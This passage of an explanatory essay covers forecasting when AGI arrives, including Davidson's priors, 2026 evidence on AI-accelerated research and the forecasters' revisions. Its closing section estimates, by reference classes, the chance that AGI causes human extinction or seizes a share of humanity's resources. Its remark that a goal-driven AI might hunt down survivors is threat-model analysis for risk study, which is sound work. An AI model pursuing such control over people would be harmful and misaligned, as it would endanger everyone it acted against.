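Reference classes enter the calculation mainly through the first-trial probability. If the members of a class succeed within m years with probability q, then with one virtual success

N = m × (1 − q) ÷ q + 1

For example, if a quarter of ambitious research fields reach their goal within 100 years, N is 100 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 + 1 = 301, and the first-trial probability is about 1/300.

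Davidson uses four classes and describes all the resulting arguments as fairly weak.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a more aggressive view | Weakly informative |
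| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures stayed open, without picking them for their difficulty, and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. If that were the first-trial probability, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6.4%. But Davidson doubts that solving a conjecture is much like developing AGI, so he gives this rate the least influence.

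For the class he trusts most, Davidson lists 11 major advances in fields such as physics, medicine and transport, with a median completion time of 75 years. This median gives a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list contains only successes, so it overstates the chance of success, as a list of famous fears that came true would. In his conservative estimate, Davidson tries to correct for this by assuming a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which lowers the forecast to 4%. He had no count of failed projects from which to calculate the size of the correction, and he lists such a count as possible future research.

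Davidson checks the method against the technologies that people were trying to build in 2020. If ten of them could transform society, and each had a 1 in 200 chance per year of being developed, we should expect one such transformation every 20 years. That seems too many to Davidson, who expects fewer than 0.5 per decade. A first-trial probability of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 after a century of failure, so a much higher first-trial probability would predict implausibly many transformations. The class of past transformations gives only the ceiling of 1 in 130 a year described earlier, and Davidson concedes that perhaps none of its members had an impact comparable to AGI's.

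He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher", without using a formula to combine the four classes. He added that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

Davidson also lists classes the reviewers suggested, without working out what they imply. These include hard business problems, ancient ambitions such as immortality and flying to the Moon, and the time from the first idea for a technology to its realisation. The last class has two examples. Computers took about a century from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, which suggests a first-trial probability near 1/100 and would give a forecast of about 9% for 2036. Flight took more than 2,000 years from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, which suggests a first-trial probability below 1/2000 and would give a forecast under 1%.

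*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a readable explanation of the method from the research group Epoch AI, mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. His first-trial probability is 0.33%, which produces a 4% forecast for 2036 when each trial is a calendar year. A first-trial probability of 4% would produce a forecast of 15%.

### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

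A calendar year is a crude measure of research effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much research AGI needs. If each researcher-year had the same chance of success, exponential growth in the field would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about 20 years, and he sees no basis for that much precision.

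He bases the first-trial probability for this unit on how fast an ordinary field grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, he thinks counting researchers should give the same forecast as counting years. He estimates that it actually grew by about 11% a year, based mainly on the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which grew at about that rate.

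At 11%, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as much growth as he would have expected. The 64 failed years then count as about 160 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With N still at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

1 − 459/499 ≈ 8%

Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but the future chances affect the forecast more. The number of papers is only a rough guide to the number of researchers, and growth estimates based on other measures range from 3% to 21% a year. Across that range, the forecast runs from about 3% to 11%.

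Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. At the time, the largest amount was for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost about $4.6 million. Davidson assumed that computation would become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and that the largest training run would then cost either $100 million or $100 billion.

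To compare increases in computation with increases in research, he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. The total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower spending and 13% with the higher.

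He also tried estimates based on biology. In one, he assumed that AGI will need at least 10²¹ operations, enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while its developers fix the bugs. He gave an 80% chance that it will need no more than 10⁴¹, a rough figure for all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution. Spreading the 80% evenly over the 20 powers of ten in between gives each 4%, or about 4.5% after removing those that GPT-3 had already covered. Developers would cover another 3.3 powers of ten by 2036 under the lower spending assumption, for a 15% chance of AGI, and 6.3 under the higher one, for 28%.

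Davidson averaged these methods and got 15% for trials measured in computation, compared with 8% for researchers and 4% for years. He acknowledged that the biological estimates departed somewhat from the spirit of a method meant to ignore how AI works.

### The possibility that AGI is impossible

All the priors so far imply that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. To allow for an unknown limit, Davidson gives some initial weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. In his central estimate, this weight is 10%, based partly on the absence of a known limit and the existence of brains. Failures to build AGI then raise the weight, because failure is certain if AGI is impossible and less than certain otherwise.

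With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 299/363, or about 82%, if AGI is possible. The weight on impossibility becomes

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82) ≈ 12%

So 64 years without AGI are hardly any evidence for a permanent limit, if we expected it to take centuries anyway. For someone who expected quick success, they are strong evidence. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 64 failures is only 1/65, and a starting weight of 20% rises to

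0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 65) ≈ 94%

(In the forum discussion, Davidson gives this figure as 92%.)

The table starts from a weight of 20% on impossibility in every row.

| First-trial probability, if AGI is possible | Weight on impossibility after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 1.1% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% |
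| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% |

The forecast rises with the first-trial probability up to a point and then falls. Laplace's rule, which gave the highest forecast when AGI was assumed to be possible, now gives the lowest. With these trials, starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible keeps the forecast below about 8%, whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson treats the big jumps near the top of the table as another reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities, since he finds it implausible that 64 years of failure could nearly prove AGI impossible.

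Davidson put some extra weight on "impossible" to represent the view that AGI needs so many separate advances that a century of work would almost certainly not be enough. So a forecaster who is sure that no law of nature forbids AGI might still want to keep some of the 10%.

### How Davidson reaches 8%

Davidson's central estimate starts with 30% on each kind of trial and 10% on impossibility. He updates the weights on the kinds of trial the same way he updates the weight on impossibility, so a rule that gave AGI a high probability of arriving by 2020 loses weight. Suppose we start with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 failures, the weight on 1/10 falls from a third to about 7%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

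Unlike an average of two growth rates, the average of two probabilities for the same event is a usable forecast.

Davidson's central estimate is 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%. For his low estimate of 1%, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, puts 20% on impossibility and gives computation no weight. For his high estimate of 18%, he uses 1/100, puts most of the weight on researchers and computation, and mostly starts counting in 2000 or later, which removes most of the failures. He calls both ends quite extreme because each combines several independent choices in the same direction. For AGI by 2100, his central estimate is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

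Only some of this comes from data:

| Input | Source | Effect on the chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | Judgment, informed by four reference classes | 1.5% at 1/1000, 9% at 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | Judgment | 3.6% with 0.5, 4.2% with 1 |
| Start date | Judgment, after which the failed years are a simple count | 4.2% from 1956, 4.8% from 2000 |
| Growth in AI research | Data, though the measures disagree | 3% to 11% |
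| Growth in computation | Data up to 2020, then forecasts of price and spending | 7% to 13%, using the comparison with research |
| Weight on each kind of trial | Judgment | 4% for years alone, 15% for computation alone |
| Weight on impossibility | Judgment | 4.2% with none, 3.2% with 20% |

(Where a row doesn't say otherwise, the first-trial probability is 1/300.)

The prior also leaves out obvious evidence. In 2021 a reader could see that existing systems were far from AGI and might have ruled it out for the next few years. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%, mostly because there would be fewer years left. In this method, the passing years affect the estimate only in this way, so evidence about what AI systems can do has to be added afterwards as a separate update.

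### Is the chance the same every year?

The harshest critic, a LessWrong reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, called the conclusions worthless. They objected to modelling AGI as a series of trials with a constant chance of success, because early attempts at an invention have essentially no chance. Thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb, but a bulb became nearly inevitable once materials and theory improved.

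Another reader answered that inventors often succeed by trial and error. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, and each had a similar chance of working. The critic replied that Edison's tests came at the very end of the process, about 40 years after somebody had patented an incandescent bulb. This seems right. A constant chance of success may describe the last few years of a search, but it describes the whole history of an invention poorly.

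Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and tries to show that it doesn't matter much. One of his alternative models requires several independent achievements for AGI, such as human-level vision and human-level planning. This makes success in the first decades very unlikely. If the chance of AGI within 100 years stays at 25%, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100, because the model moves some of the probability from the early years to the years between 2021 and 2036.

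In Appendix 12 he drops the trials altogether. A forecaster can instead draw a curve showing how likely AGI would have seemed in 1956 to arrive in each later year. Repeated trials are one way to produce this curve, but we can judge it without believing in them. He argues that any reasonable curve with the same starting assumptions would give a forecast within a factor of two of his, though he admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

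A simple check supports him. Suppose we spread the 25% evenly over the 100 years from 1957. Then 4% falls between 2021 and 2036, and 16% falls before 2021. Since AGI had not arrived by 2021, we divide 4% by 84% and get 4.8%, close to the original 4.2%.

But suppose that AGI had no chance of arriving before 2021, as the critic thinks is typical of early attempts, and that the same 25% is spread evenly over the remaining 36 years. The forecast becomes 16/36 × 25%, or 11%, which is outside the factor of two. Davidson would reject this curve because he thinks nobody in 1956 could reasonably have been sure that AGI would take more than 64 years. The critic could correctly answer that we knew more by 2020, but that answer relies on evidence about how AI works, which the method deliberately leaves out.

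The same evidence could also lower the forecast. Davidson's model of separate achievements assumes only that at least one was missing in 2020. If we knew that three independent achievements were missing, then even under Laplace's optimistic rule, which gives each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of getting all three by then would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. A forecaster who accepts the method must therefore be willing to make no claim about how many achievements remain.

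### Is there a first trial?

The LessWrong critic also doubted that "first trial" means anything for AGI. Nobody can say when people began trying to build it, so a probability for that moment looks arbitrary.

This matters less than it seems to, because with one virtual success the forecast depends on N and n only through their sum. Starting at 1/300 and seeing 64 failures gives the same forecast as starting at 1/364 and seeing none. We could skip the history and start with a 1 in 364 chance of AGI in 2021, which would fall slightly with each further failure. Anyone who dislikes the idea of a first trial can argue about the 1 in 364 directly.

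Davidson's method also avoids Laplace's problem with the length of a trial, because the forecaster fixes the chance of success over a long period and derives the first-trial probability from it. Suppose we think the first 20 years had a 10% chance of success. The first-trial probability is then 1/181 if a trial is a year and 1/2161 if it is a month, and both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

Sempere raised a harder objection, that the method may count the same failures twice. Davidson chose a low first-trial probability partly because AGI is "highly ambitious", but perhaps we only know that because 65 years of research have failed. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he accepted that hindsight might have made his range too low. Anyone choosing the number in 2021 probably couldn't be sure of avoiding this.

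Sempere also raised the observer selection effect. If AGI had arrived early and been very dangerous, nobody would be alive to count the years without it, so the 64 failures are slightly weaker evidence than they appear. The correction would be small at a first-trial probability of 1/300, because the failures hardly affect the forecast.

### How much weight can the number bear?

Robin Hanson, another reviewer, opens his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by remarking that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear at the start, while in others "key assumptions are scattered throughout the paper". Readers of Davidson's report have to search for some of its assumptions. The formula takes one line, but the correction for failed projects and the extra weight on impossibility are much easier to miss, and both change the answer.

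Davidson says he set the final weights by intuition, and he published a tool that lets readers enter their own. Two people whose estimates differ, say 2% and 15%, can use it to check whether they disagree about the difficulty of AGI, the importance of computation or the start date, but not to find out who is right.

A single figure such as 8% also doesn't show how much new evidence should change it. We would give heads a 50% chance for a coin we know to be fair, and also for a bent coin we have never tossed, but ten tails in a row should change our minds only about the bent one. Within each rule, the number of virtual successes captures this difference. Averaging the rules loses that information, so anyone who quotes the 8% should also quote the range of 1% to 18%.

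The method might also give too much probability to things that will never happen. People have looked for the philosopher's stone for centuries, and a careless forecaster could count each year of that search as another trial. Davidson answers that the inputs would be different, since the search began much earlier, hardly anyone is working on it now, and the weight on impossibility should be far higher. One reader of the forum post suggested applying the method to mind reading and to accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead, and Davidson agreed that it could be used this way.

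These replies are reasonable, but they rely on the forecaster to choose sensible inputs for each technology, and we can't tell from AGI alone whether forecasters do this well. Davidson suggested testing this by listing the things that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying the method to each, and checking whether those given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. He left that for future work, so his 8% lacked the kind of track record that British planners had when they budgeted for railways.

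## Updating the prior when direct evidence arrives

Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems can do when estimating 8%. By late 2026 there is a lot of evidence about that, and a forecaster has to decide how far to move the estimate in response.

Evidence about the case itself should outweigh a prior based on past cases when that evidence is much more likely under one answer than under the other. The fast neutrons that Szilard and Zinn saw were evidence of this kind.

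### How far evidence moves an estimate

The rule is the one for missing evidence, and it works just as well for evidence that turns up:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 8% is odds of 0.08 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.087. Suppose some observation had a 60% chance of turning up by now if AGI will arrive by 2036, and a 3% chance if it won't. Its likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds rise to 1.74, which is a probability of about 63%. The table also gives results for weaker and stronger evidence, starting from Davidson's low, central and high estimates. All three ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured one for AGI.

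| Starting probability | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% | 50% |
| 8% | 21% | 63% | 90% |
| 18% | 40% | 81% | 96% |

The 3% in this example is the hard number to estimate, because it requires imagining a world in which AI looks the way it does today but AGI is still more than ten years off. Even an impressive result can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. For example, chess programs would probably have beaten the world champion in the 1990s whether AGI was 40 years away or 400.

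If the observation in the example doesn't turn up, the likelihood ratio for its absence is 0.40 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.41, which lowers the prior from 8% to 3.5%.

### Counting only the years without AGI

Davidson's simplest rule, with calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, will have counted 70 failures by the end of 2026. The chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 is then

1 − 369/379 ≈ 2.6%

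In 2021, with sixteen years left, it was 4.2%.

The rule would give the same 2.6% whether AI systems had not improved since 1956 or one of them was a single step short of AGI. So 2.6% is only a starting point for a forecast. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise it to 35%.

### Can AI systems choose good experiments?

AI researchers spend much of their time deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. If AI systems could do this well, AI companies would depend less on a small number of skilled people, and AGI might arrive sooner.

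*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The system under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on one chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

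Each AI system's ratio is the computing that the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing that the system needed. The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The ratio for GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03. The ratio for leading systems doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

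Final scores, by contrast, have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. The two results are compatible because a system can match the expert's best score in half the time and then improve only slightly on it.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model check 540 of the systems' submissions for new ideas, and it found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. It found none in the human experts' submissions either, so this doesn't distinguish AI systems from experts, at least on 40-hour problems. Hiding the scoring method seems more damaging, since it roughly halved the efficiency of the two systems tested, although this was on four problems, which are too few to be sure.

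TasteVal also supplies the research problem, and choosing one may be the harder part of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

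A system that designs experiments more efficiently than experts is more likely to exist in 2026 if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is above 1. The ratio would be higher if the system were also good at choosing questions.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The evidence that moved forecasters most in 2026 came from inside Anthropic. From August to October, a team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated whether AI was accelerating the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The factor of two ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.

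METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. It also reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that progress is 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this by November had been below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

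All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard requires more ability than Davidson's definition of AGI, though it doesn't limit the cost. Moving from 2.6% to 35–65% requires a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 70, and their deadline is nine years earlier.

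They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
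| Run the group's main model, keeping only futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method takes the 1.7 as given, which is risky when the model itself thought so high a figure very unlikely. Suppose there was a 4% chance that the true speed-up was that large. Suppose also that METR's evidence would point to such a figure 80% of the time if it was true and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Then the chance that it is true is

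(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

These inputs are invented, and the surprise could also mean the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with it but reached no strong conclusion. Their overall forecast is later than February 2027, so they evidently don't rely on this method alone.

Davidson, who proposed the 8% prior, has also updated. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a "strong update" towards AI soon automating AI research, and a moderate one towards the view that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

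### The case for later dates

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then had second thoughts. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that forecasters have read too much into those findings.

One objection concerns the cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but not in the computing used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more computing to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

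software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45

and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. One could reply that if AI gave Anthropic the reason to buy more computing, AI was still behind the whole speed-up. But a company has to pay for chips and wait for them, so a speed-up that depends on chips can't feed on itself as freely as one that needs only software.

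Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as METR's result requires. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much help would be needed. Progress comes from better methods and from larger training runs, so a company that wants to double its progress through methods alone has to find them two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of that speedup. The requirement rises as the easy ideas run out, perhaps to ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at 12 times.

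The agreement between ten and 12 looks reassuring, as the agreement between Kelvin's two ages did. Tadepalli checks it by asking what researchers would give up to keep AI. In Greenblatt's model, if AI makes labour seven times as productive, losing it is as bad as losing a share L of experimental computing, where

(1 − L)^0.45 = 7^(−0.55)

This makes L about 91%. Tadepalli suspects that few Anthropic researchers would accept such a trade. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. In the same formula, 30% implies that labour is only about 1.3 times as productive.

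That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers use different models from Anthropic's. The figure also comes from a survey. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. If we distrust the 12 for that reason, we shouldn't put much weight on the 1.3 either.

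Tadepalli also points out that an AI that automates AI research might still be slow to master other work, for example because nobody has collected the data it would need to learn from. This would hold even if METR were right about everything, because METR studied a different question, whether AI is automating AI research. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, likewise treats self-improvement and superintelligence as separate claims. METR's report may have a high likelihood ratio for self-improvement and one close to 1 for whether superintelligence follows from it.

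Evidence from everyday work also favours later dates. Forecasters often measure AI by the longest task it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a human would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes (133 times shorter), and Google's was about nine minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

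The result depends heavily on the required success rate, however. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) an automated "research intern" that can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. One company's systems can therefore appear able to handle tasks of 12 minutes or of several days. An 80% standard may also be unfair to them, since no system could meet it if more than one task in five were impossible. Naam discusses this objection and another, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead.

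Tadepalli and Naam give good reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive by 2027, but weaker reasons to doubt that it will arrive by 2036. To keep the estimate for 2036 near 8%, a forecaster would have to believe that the evidence from 2026 was almost as likely in a world without AGI by 2036 as in a world with it. If the evidence is even five times as likely in a world with AGI by 2036, the estimate rises from 8% to 30%.

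### When the reference class itself changes

Evidence about AI can also change the reference class that a forecaster started from. One of Davidson's four classes was notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had resolved about 1 in 170 a year. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, from the same month, the model had been given about 4,000 problems.

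OpenAI's model solved or made partial progress on 9.3% of the 4,000 problems, while AI Impacts found that 0.6% of conjectures were fully resolved per year. These rates aren't directly comparable. The conjectures were all notable, but many of OpenAI's problems may have been obscure or easier. Any mathematician could work on the conjectures during the year, while OpenAI's figure comes from one model's attempt at each problem. Repeating the exercise wouldn't yield another 9.3%, since the model has already solved the problems it found easiest.

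The annual rate of 1 in 170 no longer applies to problems that AI systems are working on. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 24 of 4,000 problems. OpenAI would have matched that in one release if only one in 15 of its 372 results were a full solution, though this comparison assumes the problems were as hard as the conjectures.

The old rate came from decades in which only people proved theorems, which is no longer the case, whereas the causes of Flyvbjerg's railway overruns have not changed. When the cause behind a base rate changes, a forecaster should count only the cases since the change, even though there are fewer of them. The same problem arises with TasteVal's history. A single trend line from 2023 to 2026 fits the data poorly, and separate lines before and after December 2025 fit well, but the second line covers less than a year.

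However, it would be a mistake to put the new rate for mathematics into Davidson's prior and then also update on AI's achievements, because once AI systems solve conjectures, the rate already contains evidence about AI.

### Mistakes in updating

Counting correlated evidence twice is probably the easiest of these mistakes to make. Two likelihood ratios of 5 can be multiplied to give 25 only if, whichever answer is true, seeing one observation doesn't change the probability of the other. If the second observation merely repeats the first, the combined ratio stays at 5. A prior of 8% rises to 68% with a ratio of 25, but only to 30% with a ratio of 5.

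The AI Futures Project's methods share many inputs, so their agreement on 2027 is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent estimates would be. Other people's forecasts also share inputs. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects new predictions from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others, many of them made in response to METR's report. Anyone who updates on the report and then on each of those predictions counts the report several times.

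One observation can also have rival explanations. Anthropic's faster progress might mean that AI is doing more of the research, or that AI research has turned out to be easier than people thought. Davidson points out that doubting the first explanation means giving more weight to the second. A forecaster can divide the evidence between the two but can't count all of it toward both.

Some people make the opposite mistake and keep the prior's low number out of habit. Moving from 8% to 10% implies a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 for everything learned about AI since 2021. A sceptic may have grounds for that, but needs to explain why systems that outdo experts at designing experiments would be almost as likely to exist if AGI were far off as if it were near. Tadepalli complains that people on the other side update asymmetrically. Anyone who raised an estimate because of METR's report should be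 willing to lower it when OpenAI's researchers put a modest value on AI.

Forecasters also extrapolate trends without a reason to expect them to continue. If TasteVal's 2.3 doubles every three months, it will reach about 74 in fifteen months, compared with 4.8 at the pace before December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call such results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The trend might continue if companies start training models specifically to choose experiments, or slow if further gains require new ideas, which none of the systems has yet produced.

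AI progress has been both slower and faster than earlier trends suggested. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen fairly good arguments that AI would be completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025, but it wasn't. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. By November, the AI Futures Project estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario.

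## Estimating harm and deciding whether to state a number

In 2026, forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive changed because of evidence about how fast AI is improving. Forecasters need different evidence to judge what such a system would do to people, and so far they have relied mostly on past cases and surveys of experts. Their estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and some critics think governments shouldn't rely on any of them.

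### Reference classes for harm

Freitas-Groff has made the fullest attempt to use past cases to estimate the harm from AGI, and the comparison with new species is only one part of it. Freitas-Groff sorts dozens of rates into six classes and uses each class to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction within 50 years, the share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control, or both.

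| Class | Chance of extinction, average | Chance of extinction, highest estimate | Share of resources, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capable species | 6.7% | 67% | 6% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 6.3% | 14% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 59% | |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.5% | 31% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.06% | |
| Governments and companies | | | 20% |

(For inventions, the last column is the chance that a major invention transforms the world, which Freitas-Groff uses as a substitute. Freitas-Groff's summary puts the highest estimate for AI systems at 0.1%, but that is the ten-year figure.)

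The species class includes some mild cases as well as the extinctions that followed humans. Each predatory mammal introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no effect. The speed of arrival also seems to matter. Humans wiped out 62–80% of large animal species in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Eurasia and Africa.

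These extinctions took thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff has to decide how much of that record to fit into 50 years of AGI. Practically none of it fits if AGI changes the world as slowly as a biological species does, but all of it fits if AGI's pace depends on how much computation it performs. Freitas-Groff gives weight to both possibilities.

Among known extinction threats, bioterrorism has the highest estimated risk. Extrapolating from smaller attacks gives about a 1 in 90,000 chance each year of an attack that kills everyone, or 0.06% over 50 years. Freitas-Groff expects estimates from the reference class of known extinction threats to be too low for AI, because an AI system with its own goals, unlike an asteroid, might seek out survivors.

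The product figures depend almost entirely on what counts as a defect. Manufacturers recall 59% of car models within 50 years, but the chance of dying from contaminated meat is about 2 in 10 billion. These estimates differ by a factor of nearly three billion, and it isn't clear which kind of defect a fatal flaw in AGI would resemble.

The record of AI accidents is no better, since very few have killed anyone. A bell curve fitted to the deaths gives no chance of an accident that kills eight billion people, while a curve that allows for extreme cases gives a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and Freitas-Groff considers this class uninformative about extinction.

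Governments and companies are on the list because they combine many minds and can do things no individual can. Government spending makes up 44% of the US economy, and companies own more than half of the world's assets. But organisations are made up of people, so it's hard to say how much of this people have lost.

Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. The estimated share of resources under AGI's control ranges from 5% to 60%. By these estimates, a large loss of control is much more likely than extinction. Humans and their organisations have taken over a great many resources, but no invention has yet wiped out humanity.

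Much of the range in extinction estimates comes from the choice of average. Suppose one reference class gives a probability of 0.01% and another gives 10%. Their ordinary average is about 5%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.3%. Across all of Freitas-Groff's classes, the ordinary average is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, over a hundred times lower.

The ordinary average is right if each weight is the probability that its class gives the correct rate, because that is how probabilities combine. However, the highest estimates can dominate this average. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, which also has the highest average, so the 4% figure depends heavily on the comparison between AI and a new species.

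### Getting a number from zero extinctions

If we divide the number of extinctions by the number of inventions, we get a risk of zero, which is too confident for the same reason that three sunrises don't guarantee a fourth. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a beta distribution, the family of curves that Davidson used, with both of its settings at 0.5. This amounts to adding half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. After n harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

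0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

With seven harmless inventions, this gives about 6%. With 81, it gives 0.6%.

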